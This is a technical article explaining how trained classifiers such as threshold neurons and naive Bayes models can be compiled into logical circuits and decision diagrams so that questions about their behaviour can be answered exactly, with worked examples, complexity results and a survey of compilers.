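# Compiling learned models into symbolic form to answer questions about their behaviour

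## A classifier as a logical function, and the questions one can ask of it

Compiling a learned model into symbolic form means rewriting a trained classifier as a logical object, such as a decision diagram or a restricted kind of circuit, that gives the same output on every possible input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application, or 0 or 1 for a scanned digit. Training usually produces many numbers (weights in a neural network, probabilities in a Bayesian classifier), and it is hard to tell from these alone how the classifier will behave on untried inputs. Logical formulas are easier to analyze because computer scientists have spent decades developing algorithms that determine whether a formula can ever be true, whether one formula implies another, or how many inputs make a formula true.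 These algorithms work on a classifier once it is written as a formula, and their results cover all possible inputs rather than only the few in a test set.

Adnan Darwiche's *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) places this idea within a wider programme. Logic's first role is as a basis for computation, where one solves hard problems by turning them into formulas and the formulas into well-behaved circuits. The second is learning from data and rules together. In one example, prerequisites allow students only 9 of the 16 possible combinations of four courses, so a program that knows the rules need not learn from data that the other seven never occur. The third is reasoning about machine learning systems. Many classifiers, even those that compute with numbers internally, implement discrete decision functions, which one can extract and study. One can then ask why the bank declined Maya's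 application, whether reversing the decision would take many changes to the application, and whether the bank must approve an applicant who differs from an approved one only in earning more.

### From numbers to truth values

If each of a classifier's features (its input variables) has finitely many values, a finite table can describe its whole input-output behaviour, however the classifier computes its outputs. The table lists the class assigned to each instance, where an instance is one complete assignment of values to the features. With n yes/no features, there are $2^n$ instances. If there are also only two classes, the table defines a Boolean function, a function from zeros and ones to a single zero or one. The difficulty is deriving a compact description of this function from the weights without writing out the table, which for a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels would have $2^{256}$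 rows, about $10^{77}$.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a patient is pregnant from a blood test B, a urine test U and a scan S. The classifier treats the test results as independent once the class is known. It computes the probability of pregnancy by multiplying and dividing probabilities, and outputs "yes" if the result is at least 0.90. But there are only eight combinations of test results, and on all eight the classifier matches a simple logical rule, which outputs "yes" exactly when the scan is positive or the blood and urine tests are both positive.

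In some neural networks, each neuron can also be read as a Boolean function. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) considers networks with 0/1 inputs and step activations. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Every layer therefore passes only zeros and ones to the next, so each neuron computes a Boolean function of its inputs. With smooth activations in the middle layers, this would no longer hold for every neuron, but the network as a whole would still have a truth table as long as its inputs were binary and its output was thresholded.

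Numeric features such as age or income must first be divided into intervals. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial gives the example of a decision tree that compares age only with 18 and 40, and body-mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. Two people who fall in the same intervals always get the same class, so the infinitely many possible inputs reduce to 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of intervals, six of which lead to "yes". The same method works for random forests that decide by majority vote. It does not work for a neuron that weighs two real-valued inputs against each other, because the neuron's decision boundary is a slanted line, which no finite grid of intervals can reproduce exactly.

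Each class has a class formula, which is true on exactly the instances that the classifier puts in that class. In the same tutorial, Darwiche defines a classifier as a set of class formulas that are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so every instance satisfies exactly one of them. One of the examples has three features with three values each, which gives 27 instances, and its three class formulas divide these into groups of 20, 3 and 4. With two classes, a single formula is enough, because the other is its negation. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the "yes" formula of the pregnancy classifier is S ∨ (B ∧ U).

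### A neuron with three inputs

Shi and colleagues illustrate the step from weights to logic with a neuron small enough to work through by hand. It has three binary inputs and fires (outputs 1) when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output | How many of A, B, ¬C are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
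| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 2 |

Four of the eight instances are positive, and they are exactly the rows where at least two of A, B and ¬C hold. The neuron takes a majority vote in which C votes backwards. A line of algebra shows why. Write C as 1 − ¬C and move the constant across, and the condition becomes 1.15A + 0.95B + 1.05(¬C) ≥ 1.57. No single weight reaches 1.57, while even the two smallest together make 2.00. As a formula, Shi and colleagues give

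f = [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B],

which reads: if C is off, one of A and B is enough, and if C is on, both must be on.

The logical function leaves out much of the neuron's numerical detail. The largest sum among the negative rows is 0.10 and the smallest among the positive rows is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same decisions. The simpler neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 also computes the same function. The instance A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 is worth remembering because all three votes are in favour, so it is positive by a comfortable margin, and there is more than one good explanation for why it is positive.

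### Exact, imitated, sampled

Compilation in this sense is exact, meaning that the compiled form and the classifier agree on every instance. Anything one proves about the compiled form is therefore also true of the classifier. Two more familiar ways of studying a classifier are not exact in this sense.

One can train a simple surrogate, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the complicated model, and then read the surrogate instead. For the neuron above, the surrogate "fire whenever A is on" gives the same output on six of the eight instances, and no other single-feature rule does better. That may be good enough for a rough picture, but someone who relied on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that B and C are irrelevant, and would predict the wrong output for A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

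The other way is to sample, which means running the classifier on many inputs, often small variations on one instance, and reporting the pattern. Sampling can find a counterexample to a claim about the classifier, but it can't prove that none exists unless it covers every input. If a property fails on just one of the $2^{256}$ images mentioned earlier, a million random draws have roughly a one in $10^{71}$ chance of hitting it. Unlike compilation, though, both methods work on almost any classifier of any size.

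Exactness is also relative to the function one compiles. A formula derived from ideal arithmetic can disagree with the deployed program when a weighted sum is very close to a threshold, because the computer's rounding can move the sum to the other side. This does not happen with the three-input neuron, whose weighted sums are all well away from the threshold.

### Five queries

A query is a precisely stated question about the function. Five of them recur constantly, and f can illustrate them all.

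A formula is satisfiable if some instance makes it true, and any such instance is called a satisfying input. Testing a class formula alone is rarely interesting, since it only shows whether the classifier ever assigns that class. Adding a condition turns the query into a search for an instance in the class that meets the condition. For example, the neuron can fire when C is on, because f ∧ C has the satisfying input A = B = C = 1. It cannot fire when C is on and A is off, because f ∧ C ∧ ¬A is unsatisfiable.

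A formula is valid if every instance makes it true. A classifier whose formula for a class is valid puts every instance in that class. Validity is more useful after conditioning, which means fixing some variables to given values and simplifying. Conditioning f on A = 1 and B = 1 leaves ¬C ∨ C, which is valid, so those two values guarantee the output whatever the value of C. In the literature, a minimal set of values that guarantees the output is called a sufficient reason for the decision.

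One formula entails another if every input that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Entailment can express general rules about a classifier. For example, A ∧ B entails f, so the neuron fires whenever A and B are both on. Likewise, f entails A ∨ B, so the neuron never fires when both are off. A lender who wants to know whether every applicant of a certain description gets a loan can check whether the description entails the "approve" formula.

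Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same inputs satisfy both. An engineer who has rounded a network's weights or pruned some connections can test for equivalence to find out whether any decision has changed. The neuron with threshold 0.52 is equivalent to the one with threshold 0.10001, but not to the one with threshold 0.05, which also fires on A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

Counting finds how many inputs satisfy the function. For f, 4 of the 8 inputs do, including 3 of the 4 with A on. If the features are independent and the probability of each value is known, a weighted count gives the probability of a positive decision.

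The five queries are closely related. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. α entails β exactly when α ∧ ¬β is unsatisfiable, and equivalence is entailment in both directions. A formula is satisfiable if its count is above zero and valid if its count is $2^n$, so counting is at least as hard as checking either. These translations assume that one can negate and combine formulas efficiently. This holds for ordinary formulas but not for some compiled forms, so a form can be good for one query and useless for a closely related one.

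### How hard the questions are

With three features, anyone can check all the rows. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes to describe how the work needed to solve them grows with the number of features.

P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input. Evaluating a formula on a given instance is in P. NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP, with a satisfying input as the certificate. It is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for them all. Problems at least as hard as satisfiability are NP-hard, whether or not they are in NP.

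For problems in coNP, "no" answers have certificates. Validity and entailment are in coNP because one counterexample refutes either. The robustness of a decision is the number of features that must change before the output does. Shi and colleagues proved that deciding whether robustness reaches a given number is coNP-complete. The certificate for a "no" answer is a single instance that has the opposite output and differs in fewer features than that number.

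Some natural questions require one search inside another. An example is whether there are two feature values of an instance that fix the decision, whatever values the remaining features take. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 the answer is yes, since A = 1 and B = 1 suffice. The pair is a short certificate, but checking it is itself a validity problem. Theorists handle this with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step, and any coNP question too, by reversing the answer. Problems that are in NP given such an oracle make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further alternation of "there is" and "for all" adds a level. SAT solvers, programs that decide satisfiability and are often fast in practice, can stand in for the oracle, so the number of oracle calls an algorithm makes is a fair first estimate of the computation it needs.

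Counting problems have their own complexity classes. #P contains the functions that count certificates, and the standard example is counting the satisfying inputs of a formula. PP is the yes/no version, and its typical problem is majority satisfiability, which means deciding whether more than half of all instances satisfy the formula. For the neuron the answer is no, because exactly half of the instances, four of eight, satisfy it. Darwiche places NP within PP, and PP within the class NP with a PP oracle. A typical problem for that last class is deciding whether one can set some of the variables so that the formula is true for most settings of the others.

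"Hard" here means hard unless P equals NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described P versus NP as unsettled on 28 November, but a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted the month before. It held that 3-SAT, satisfiability for formulas built from clauses of three literals, needs time exponential in the number of variables n. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and which also counts satisfying inputs. OpenAI had announced its own refutation on 26 October. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported lowering his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% because of these results, then raising it to 96% when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

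Little has changed for anyone with a classifier to analyse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that even its better version is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in any computer's memory. The theory has changed more, because lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their premise, though results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

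### Paying in advance

Satisfiability is hard and counting is harder, so turning a classifier into a formula does not by itself make questions about it quick to answer. Knowledge compilation, a branch of AI, addresses this by converting the formula once, offline, into a form with special structure. The conversion may take a long time, but each online query on the result is then fast. Suppose compilation takes time K, a query on the compiled form takes q, and a solver working from the original formula takes s per query. If q is smaller than s, compilation takes less total time after more than K / (s − q) queries. A bank that must explain the same fixed classifier's decision to every rejected applicant is more likely to reach that number than an engineer with a single property to check, who may do better to use a solver.

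Compilation shifts the difficulty to the time it takes to compile or the size of the result. If every formula could be compiled in polynomial time into a form with fast satisfiability tests, satisfiability itself would be in P. Shi and colleagues point out that compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard in general. In this field, "tractable" means polynomial in the size of the compiled form, so a linear-time query on a diagram with $2^{100}$ nodes counts as tractable even though it is impossible to run in practice.

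A 1996 paper by Bart Selman and Henry Kautz was among the early landmarks in knowledge compilation. According to Darwiche, early work in the field concentrated on flat formulas, only a layer or two deep, such as sets of Horn clauses (simple if-then rules). The field changed direction in 2002, when Darwiche and Pierre Marquis allowed circuits of any depth and compared them by which queries each form can answer in polynomial time and how compactly it can express a function. Extra structure makes more queries easy but tends to make the circuit bigger. In 2003 Hei Chan and Darwiche applied compilation to learned models, turning naive Bayes classifiers into decision diagrams with identical behaviour.

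The neuron's formula already has a little of the structure that these forms require. Its two halves, ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B) and C ∧ A ∧ B, are never true together, because the first requires C to be false and the second requires it to be true. The first half has three satisfying inputs and the second has one, so we can add them to get four without writing out a truth table or counting any input twice.

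## The symbolic forms and the queries each supports

As a circuit, the neuron's formula [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B] has four gates: an OR at the top, two ANDs below it, and another OR for A ∨ B. Negation appears only on an input, C, so this is a negation normal form (NNF) circuit. A circuit's size is its number of wires. One gate can feed several others, so a circuit can be far smaller than the same formula written out. Shi and colleagues note that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be converted to NNF while at most doubling in size. The conversion helps little, because satisfiability and counting are as hard on NNF circuits as on ordinary formulas. The more useful forms are NNF circuits that obey extra rules.

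Darwiche and Marquis's *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002) covers more than a dozen such forms, and *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still treats it as the standard reference.

### Rules for the gates

The parts that feed into a gate are its branches. A circuit is decomposable if no two branches of any AND gate share a variable, and a decomposable NNF circuit is called a DNNF. The neuron's formula is a DNNF because one AND gate joins ¬C to a part whose variables are A and B, and the other joins C, A and B.

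A circuit is deterministic if no instance makes two branches of the same OR gate true. A DNNF that is also deterministic is a d-DNNF. The neuron's formula meets this condition at its top OR, where the value of C determines which branch can be true, but not at A ∨ B, because A and B can both be true. Rewriting A ∨ B as A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) makes the formula deterministic.

Smoothness requires all branches of an OR gate to mention the same variables. In the repaired part, one branch mentions only A and the other mentions A and B. Replacing A with A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B) fixes this without changing the function, and the neuron is now a smooth d-DNNF:

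[¬C ∧ ((A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B)) ∨ (¬A ∧ B))] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B].

Darwiche and Marquis show that smoothing takes polynomial time and preserves decomposability and determinism. They also find that neither determinism nor smoothness makes any query tractable without decomposability.

In an OR-decomposable circuit, the branches of every OR gate share no variables, just as decomposability requires of AND gates. The pregnancy classifier's formula, S ∨ (B ∧ U), is OR-decomposable, but the neuron's is not. Negating a DNNF by De Morgan's laws swaps its ANDs and ORs, so the result is always OR-decomposable.

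Checking whether an OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-hard, according to *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024). Compilers therefore usually build each OR gate as a decision gate, which has the form (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), where X is a single variable. This form guarantees determinism, and *A Circus of Circuits* (2024) notes that a program can check in linear time that every OR gate has it. A DNNF whose OR gates are all decision gates is called a decision-DNNF.

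### Decision diagrams and their relatives

A binary decision diagram consists of decision gates all the way down. People draw each gate as a node that tests one variable and has two exits, and an instance follows the exits to a final 0 or 1. In a free binary decision diagram (FBDD), no path tests the same variable twice, which is decomposability in another guise. An OBDD also requires every path to test the variables in the same order. With the order A, B, C, the neuron needs four nodes:

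| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | B | output 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | B | node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

The instance A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 goes through nodes 1, 3 and 4 and ends at 0, the correct output for its weighted sum of 0.10. Nodes 2 and 3 both lead to node 4, whereas a decision tree would have to repeat the test on C.

A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, branches on several variables at once. It follows a vtree, a binary tree with the variables at its leaves, instead of a variable order. Each branching divides the settings of the variables on the left of the vtree into groups and assigns each group a function of the variables on the right. With A and B on the left and C on the right, the neuron splits into three cases. If A and B are both on, the output is 1. If exactly one is on, the output is ¬C, and if neither is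 on, the output is 0. The groups together cover every setting and never overlap, so the corresponding OR gate is deterministic.

Structured d-DNNFs also follow a vtree, but their OR gates need only be deterministic, and the groups need not cover every setting. An OBDD is the special case where the vtree splits off one variable at a time. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) describes how to rewrite an OBDD as a structured d-DNNF in linear time.

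### Satisfiability in one pass

The satisfiability test for a DNNF works from the leaves up. A literal (a variable or its negation) is satisfiable, and the constant "false" is not. An OR gate is satisfiable if at least one of its branches is, and an AND gate is satisfiable if all of its branches are. The AND rule depends on decomposability. Because no two branches share a variable, their satisfying assignments can be combined without conflict. The rule fails for A ∧ ¬A, where both branches are satisfiable but the whole is not. The test processes each wire once, so its running time is linear in the size of the circuit.

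To check whether the neuron can fire with C on and A off, we condition the formula on those values. This replaces ¬C in the left half and A in the right half with "false", so both AND gates output false and the neuron can't fire. Darwiche and Marquis use the same method to test whether a formula entails a clause (an OR of literals). They set every literal in the clause to false, and the formula entails the clause if no assignment satisfies what remains. To test whether f entails A ∨ B, for example, we switch both features off.

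Conditioning can also be used to list satisfying inputs. The search fixes the variables one at a time, tests satisfiability after each choice, and backtracks as soon as a partial choice cannot be completed. This avoids long searches where there are no solutions, so the time between one satisfying input and the next is polynomial. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020), in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, call this polynomial delay and point out that fast conditioning and a fast satisfiability test are enough to achieve it.

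On an OR-decomposable circuit, a similar pass tests validity. An AND gate is valid if and only if all its branches are. An OR gate is valid if and only if at least one branch is, because otherwise one could take a falsifying instance for each branch and combine them into one that falsifies the whole gate.

### Counting, gate by gate

On a smooth d-DNNF, counting uses the same upward pass with numbers in place of yes and no. Each literal counts 1. AND gates multiply, because any satisfying setting of one branch can go with any satisfying setting of another. OR gates add, because determinism rules out counting an instance twice. For the neuron:

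| Gate | Made of | Count |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | B ∨ ¬B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| g2 | A ∧ g1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| g3 | ¬A ∧ B | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| g4 | g2 ∨ g3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| g5 | ¬C ∧ g4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| g6 | C ∧ A ∧ B | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| g7 | g5 ∨ g6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The result matches the truth table. The number of additions and multiplications is linear in the size of the circuit, although the values being added and multiplied can have many digits when there are many features.

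Smoothing A ∨ B without making it deterministic gives (A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B)) ∨ (B ∧ (A ∨ ¬A)). Each branch counts 2, so the OR gate counts 4. But A ∨ B has only three satisfying inputs, and A = B = 1 is counted twice because it satisfies both branches. A program that used this count would conclude that A ∨ B is valid. If the neuron's circuit contained this part, the total would be 5 of 8, and the neuron would seem to fire on a majority of instances when it fires on exactly half.

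Without smoothness, the count is too low. In A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), each branch counts 1, for a total of 2 instead of 3, because the first branch leaves out B, which can take two values. Many programs skip the smoothing and instead double a branch's count for each variable it omits.

Counting a d-DNNF's satisfying assignments also shows whether it is valid, so a program can condition it on some feature values and check whether those values guarantee the decision. Explanations of individual decisions depend on this check, called the implicant test.

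*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use counts to find the k-th satisfying input in dictionary order. Suppose we want the neuron's third, reading the features in the order A, B, C with 0 before 1. One satisfying input has A = 0, so the third has A = 1 and is the second of the inputs that do. One of those has B = 0, so the third has B = 1 and is the first of the inputs that remain, which has C = 0. Choosing k at random gives a uniformly random satisfying input.

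### The knowledge compilation map

The table combines the 2002 map with later results on the forms that follow a vtree. "Yes" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, "no*" means none exists unless P = NP, and "no" means none exists even if P = NP. In the rows that involve two circuits, the last three columns assume both circuits follow the same vtree or variable order.

| Query or operation | DNNF | d-DNNF | Structured d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD |
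|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (satisfiability) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Validity | no* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Implicant test | no* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entailment of a clause | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entailment between two circuits | no* | no* | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivalence of two circuits | no* | unknown | yes | yes | yes |
| Counting | no* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
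| Enumeration | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditioning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forgetting many variables | yes | no* | no | no | no |
| Conjunction of two circuits | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Negation | no* | unknown | no | yes | yes |

Most of the "no*" entries for DNNF arise because any formula in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs of literals) is already a DNNF, and testing such formulas for validity is coNP-hard. For a classifier with two classes, compiling both class formulas into DNNF avoids this test. A set of feature values guarantees "yes" exactly when the "no" formula, conditioned on those values, is unsatisfiable, which is easy to check on a DNNF.

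Forgetting a variable X means replacing a formula with one that doesn't mention X and is true exactly when some value of X would make the original true. Forgetting C in the neuron's formula leaves A ∨ B, the condition under which the neuron fires for at least one value of C. On a DNNF, this is done by replacing every C and every ¬C with "true", which turns the neuron's formula into (A ∨ B) ∨ (A ∧ B). The result is equivalent to A ∨ B, but the two branches of the top OR now overlap, so the formula is no longer deterministic and no longer supports counting.

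No algorithm can always keep an OBDD small when forgetting variables. Given any OR of ANDs, we can add one new selector variable for each AND. A small OBDD can represent the result by reading the selectors first, then checking only the AND picked out by the first selector that is on. Forgetting the selectors gives back the original formula, and some formulas of this kind have no small OBDD or SDD. This matters for classifiers because many encodings of a learned model add auxiliary variables that must later be forgotten.

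According to the 2002 map, DNNF and d-DNNF do not support conjunction in polynomial time unless P = NP. This now holds without the condition. Calí and Razgon (2025), in *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF*, consider one formula for the horizontal lines of an n-by-n grid and another for the vertical lines. Both formulas have linear-size decision-DNNFs that read the variables in the same fixed order. Their conjunction describes the whole grid and needs exponential size even as a DNNF.

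The two "unknown" entries have been there since 2002. The one for negation was still open in 2024, when *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* settled the structured case.

### Comparing two circuits

A program can conjoin two OBDDs with the same variable order by following both at once and creating a node for each pair of positions it reaches, so the number of nodes it creates is at most the product of the two sizes. To negate an OBDD, it swaps the final 0 and 1. With these two operations it can also test whether f entails g, which is true exactly when f ∧ ¬g is unsatisfiable. Equivalence is easier still to test, because each function has only one fully reduced OBDD for a given order, so the program can compare the two graphs directly.

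If the two diagrams use different orders, the next variable in one may not be the next in the other, so the paired walk no longer works. Darwiche and Marquis show that equivalence is still tractable for OBDDs with different orders, but entailment and conjunction are not unless P = NP. Anyone comparing a network before and after pruning should therefore compile both versions with the same order. The product bound also applies to only one conjunction at a time, so conjoining a hundred small diagrams can multiply their sizes together.

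SDDs work in much the same way when they share a vtree. Conjoining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but Shi and colleagues note that the result may not be compressed, meaning that different groups may lead to the same function when they should form one group. The diagram's uniqueness depends on compression.

In May 2026, Berkholz and Micun (*Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits*, 2026) knew of no polynomial-time equivalence test for SDDs and structured d-DNNFs with different vtrees. In September, *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (2026) gave one that works under certain conditions for tree decision diagrams, which follow a vtree but are less compact than SDDs. The algorithm rebuilds one diagram on the other's vtree. If the diagram grows too large during rebuilding, the two are not equivalent. Otherwise, the algorithm applies the usual test for diagrams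 with the same vtree.

An ordinary d-DNNF has no vtree to share. Darwiche and Marquis knew of no deterministic polynomial-time test for the equivalence of two d-DNNFs, and thought one unlikely to exist because researchers had already searched hard for such a test for FBDDs. They credit a good randomised test to Blum, Chandra and Wegman for FBDDs and to Darwiche and Huang for d-DNNFs. It turns each circuit into a polynomial by replacing AND with multiplication, OR with addition and ¬X with 1 − x. Determinism ensures that the polynomial equals the function whenever every variable is 0 or 1. Decomposability ensures that no variable is squared, and two such polynomials are identical if they agree on all 0/1 inputs. The test therefore compares the two polynomials at a random point with values other than 0 and 1.

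The neuron's d-DNNF becomes (1 − c)(a + (1 − a)b) + cab, and its OBDD becomes (1 − a)b(1 − c) + a(b + (1 − b)(1 − c)). At a = 2, b = 3, c = 5, both equal 34. The neuron with threshold 0.05 also fires on A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, so its polynomial has the extra term a(1 − b)c and equals 14 at the same point. Different values prove that two circuits are not equivalent. Circuits that are not equivalent can still give equal values, but if the program draws a value for each of the n features at random from a field of p numbers, the chance of this is at most n/p. With a thousand features and p near $2^{61}$, that is less than one in $10^{15}$.

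### How large the forms get

One form is at least as succinct as another if every circuit in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. The definition does not require that this equivalent can be found quickly. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum from OBDDs, which are useful but large, to DNNFs, which are compact but good for only a few operations. Darwiche and Marquis proved that DNNF is strictly more succinct than d-DNNF, d-DNNF than FBDD, and FBDD than OBDD. For the first result, they had to assume that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to one of its lower levels.

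The size of an OBDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests features. Consider 20 pairs of features and a function that is true if both features in at least one pair are on. An OBDD that tests the pairs one after another needs 40 nodes. One that tests the first feature of every pair before any second feature needs 2,097,150, because after 20 tests it must have a separate continuation for each of the $2^{20}$ combinations seen so far.

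For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagram small. Berkholz and Micun use functions built from graphs, with a variable for each vertex and a two-literal clause for each edge, requiring at least one of its ends to be on. The formulas are short, but the graphs are expanders, in which every set of up to half the vertices has many neighbours outside it. Any split of the variables therefore leaves many clauses with a variable on each side, and the function needs exponential size as an OBDD, an SDD or a structured d-DNNF.

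SDDs and structured d-DNNFs can both be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, according to *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*. SDDs also support nearly all of the operations that OBDDs do, which makes them an attractive replacement. Structured d-DNNFs can be smaller than SDDs, though the proven gap is only quasi-polynomial, roughly $s^{\log s}$ for a circuit of size s. That gap can still be large, since $s^{\log s}$ is about $10^{30}$ for s = 1,000.

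Calí and Razgon found that decomposable AND gates can save much more space when the variable order is fixed. Adding them to an OBDD, which has a fixed order, can make it exponentially smaller. Without a fixed order they save little in theory, because any decision-DNNF can be converted into an FBDD with at most quasi-polynomial growth. Calí and Razgon conclude that a compiler with a fixed order should take the time to look for independent parts of a problem. Even with these gates, some functions with small FBDDs need exponential size when the order is fixed.

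Extended affine decision trees can test the parity of several variables at once and still allow fast counting. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) shows that they compactly represent some functions that have no small d-DNNF, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Another compact form is the tensor train, which computes a function by multiplying a chain of matrices, with each variable's value selecting one matrix. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) credits Onaka and colleagues with showing that tensor trains are strictly more succinct than OBDDs and support the same polynomial-time operations.

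### General-purpose compilers

Most d-DNNF compilers start from a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses. They pick a variable and simplify the formula for each of its two values, which creates a decision gate. When the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, they compile each group separately and join the results with a decomposable AND. They also store each result in case the same subproblem comes up again.

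Xu and colleagues use a small example with the clauses a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ ¬b, c ∨ d ∨ a and c ∨ d ∨ b. If a is on, b must be off and c ∨ d remains. If a is off, b must be on and c ∨ d remains again, so the compiler can reuse its earlier result. Each case has three satisfying settings of c and d, so the formula has six satisfying inputs. The compilers c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD typically produce decision-DNNFs. They can handle larger formulas than SDD compilers, but the resulting circuits do not follow a common vtree, so they are hard to combine afterwards.

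Memory often limits compilation. Xu and colleagues' compiler, dkc, divides a formula into cases that exclude one another, sends these to many machines running d4, and leaves the finished pieces on those machines. They tested it on benchmarks from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, a contest for programs that count satisfying inputs, with 15 minutes and 32 GiB of memory per run. Ordinary d4 compiled 76 formulas, while dkc compiled 69 with one worker, 83 with two and 113 with 127. The gain from adding workers shrinks quickly, since going from two to 127 added only 30 formulas. On some formulas the division hurt performance, probably because it upset the variable order that kept d4's circuit small.

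The extra machines helped less with queries. On an easier set of benchmarks, ordinary d4 typically answered a batch of 500 satisfiability queries in under a tenth of a second, less time than the distributed version lost to network traffic. Splitting the circuit across machines makes sense mainly when it will not fit on one.

A learned model is usually converted to a circuit first, which makes CNF an awkward starting point for compilation. The usual translation from circuit to CNF adds auxiliary variables and obscures which gates still affect the output once some inputs are fixed. *Circuit-Aware D-DNNF Compilation* (2025) adapts an existing compiler to use the original circuit and drop variables that no longer affect the output. The modified compiler solved significantly more instances and produced smaller circuits.

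SDD compilers can avoid CNF. Shi and colleagues start with a trivial SDD for each input, then conjoin, disjoin or negate SDDs gate by gate until they reach the output. Each step takes time polynomial in the sizes of the SDDs it combines, but the SDDs can grow at every gate, and an intermediate SDD may be much larger than the final one.

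## Turning neurons, networks, Bayesian classifiers and forests into circuits

Gate-by-gate compilation starts from a circuit, but training produces weights, probabilities or trees. Each kind of classifier needs its own method for converting these to gates. This conversion is the hard part for some classifiers, while for others it is easy and the difficulty comes later, when the compiler combines the pieces.

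### Neurons and naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier decides in much the same way as a neuron with a step activation. It starts from the log-odds of the class, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Each observed feature value adds a fixed amount to this number, positive if the value is more common among "yes" cases and negative if less common. The output is "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Logistic regression has the same form, so one compiler can handle all three. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) presents such a compiler.

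Their algorithm tests the features in a fixed order and keeps a running sum. After the first few features, the rest of the decision depends only on the running sum and the features still to come. Two partial instances with the same running sum can therefore share a node. They can also share one if their sums differ but lead to the same output on every setting of the remaining features. For example, take the neuron that fires when

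2A + B + C − D ≥ 2.

With the order A, B, C, D, a full decision tree would have 15 test nodes, while the compiled OBDD has six:

| Node | Tests | Running sum on arrival | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | at least 0, below 1 | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | B | at least 0, below 1 | output 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | B | at least 2, below 3 | node 5 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | at least 1, below 2 | output 0 | node 6 |
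| 5 | C | at least 2, below 3 | node 6 | output 1 |
| 6 | D | at least 2, below 3 | output 1 | output 0 |

The third column gives each node's equivalence interval, Chan and Darwiche's term for the range of running sums for which the node is correct. The algorithm computes these intervals from the bottom up. At node 6, only D remains. A sum of 3 or more guarantees output 1, a sum below 2 guarantees output 0, and D decides the cases in between, so node 6's interval runs from 2 up to but not including 3. Node 5 tests C. If C is off, the sum stays the same and must fall in node 6's interval. If C is on, the sum rises by 1 and must reach at least 3, so it must have been at least 2 before. Node 5's interval is the range where both conditions hold, which is again from 2 up to but not including 3.

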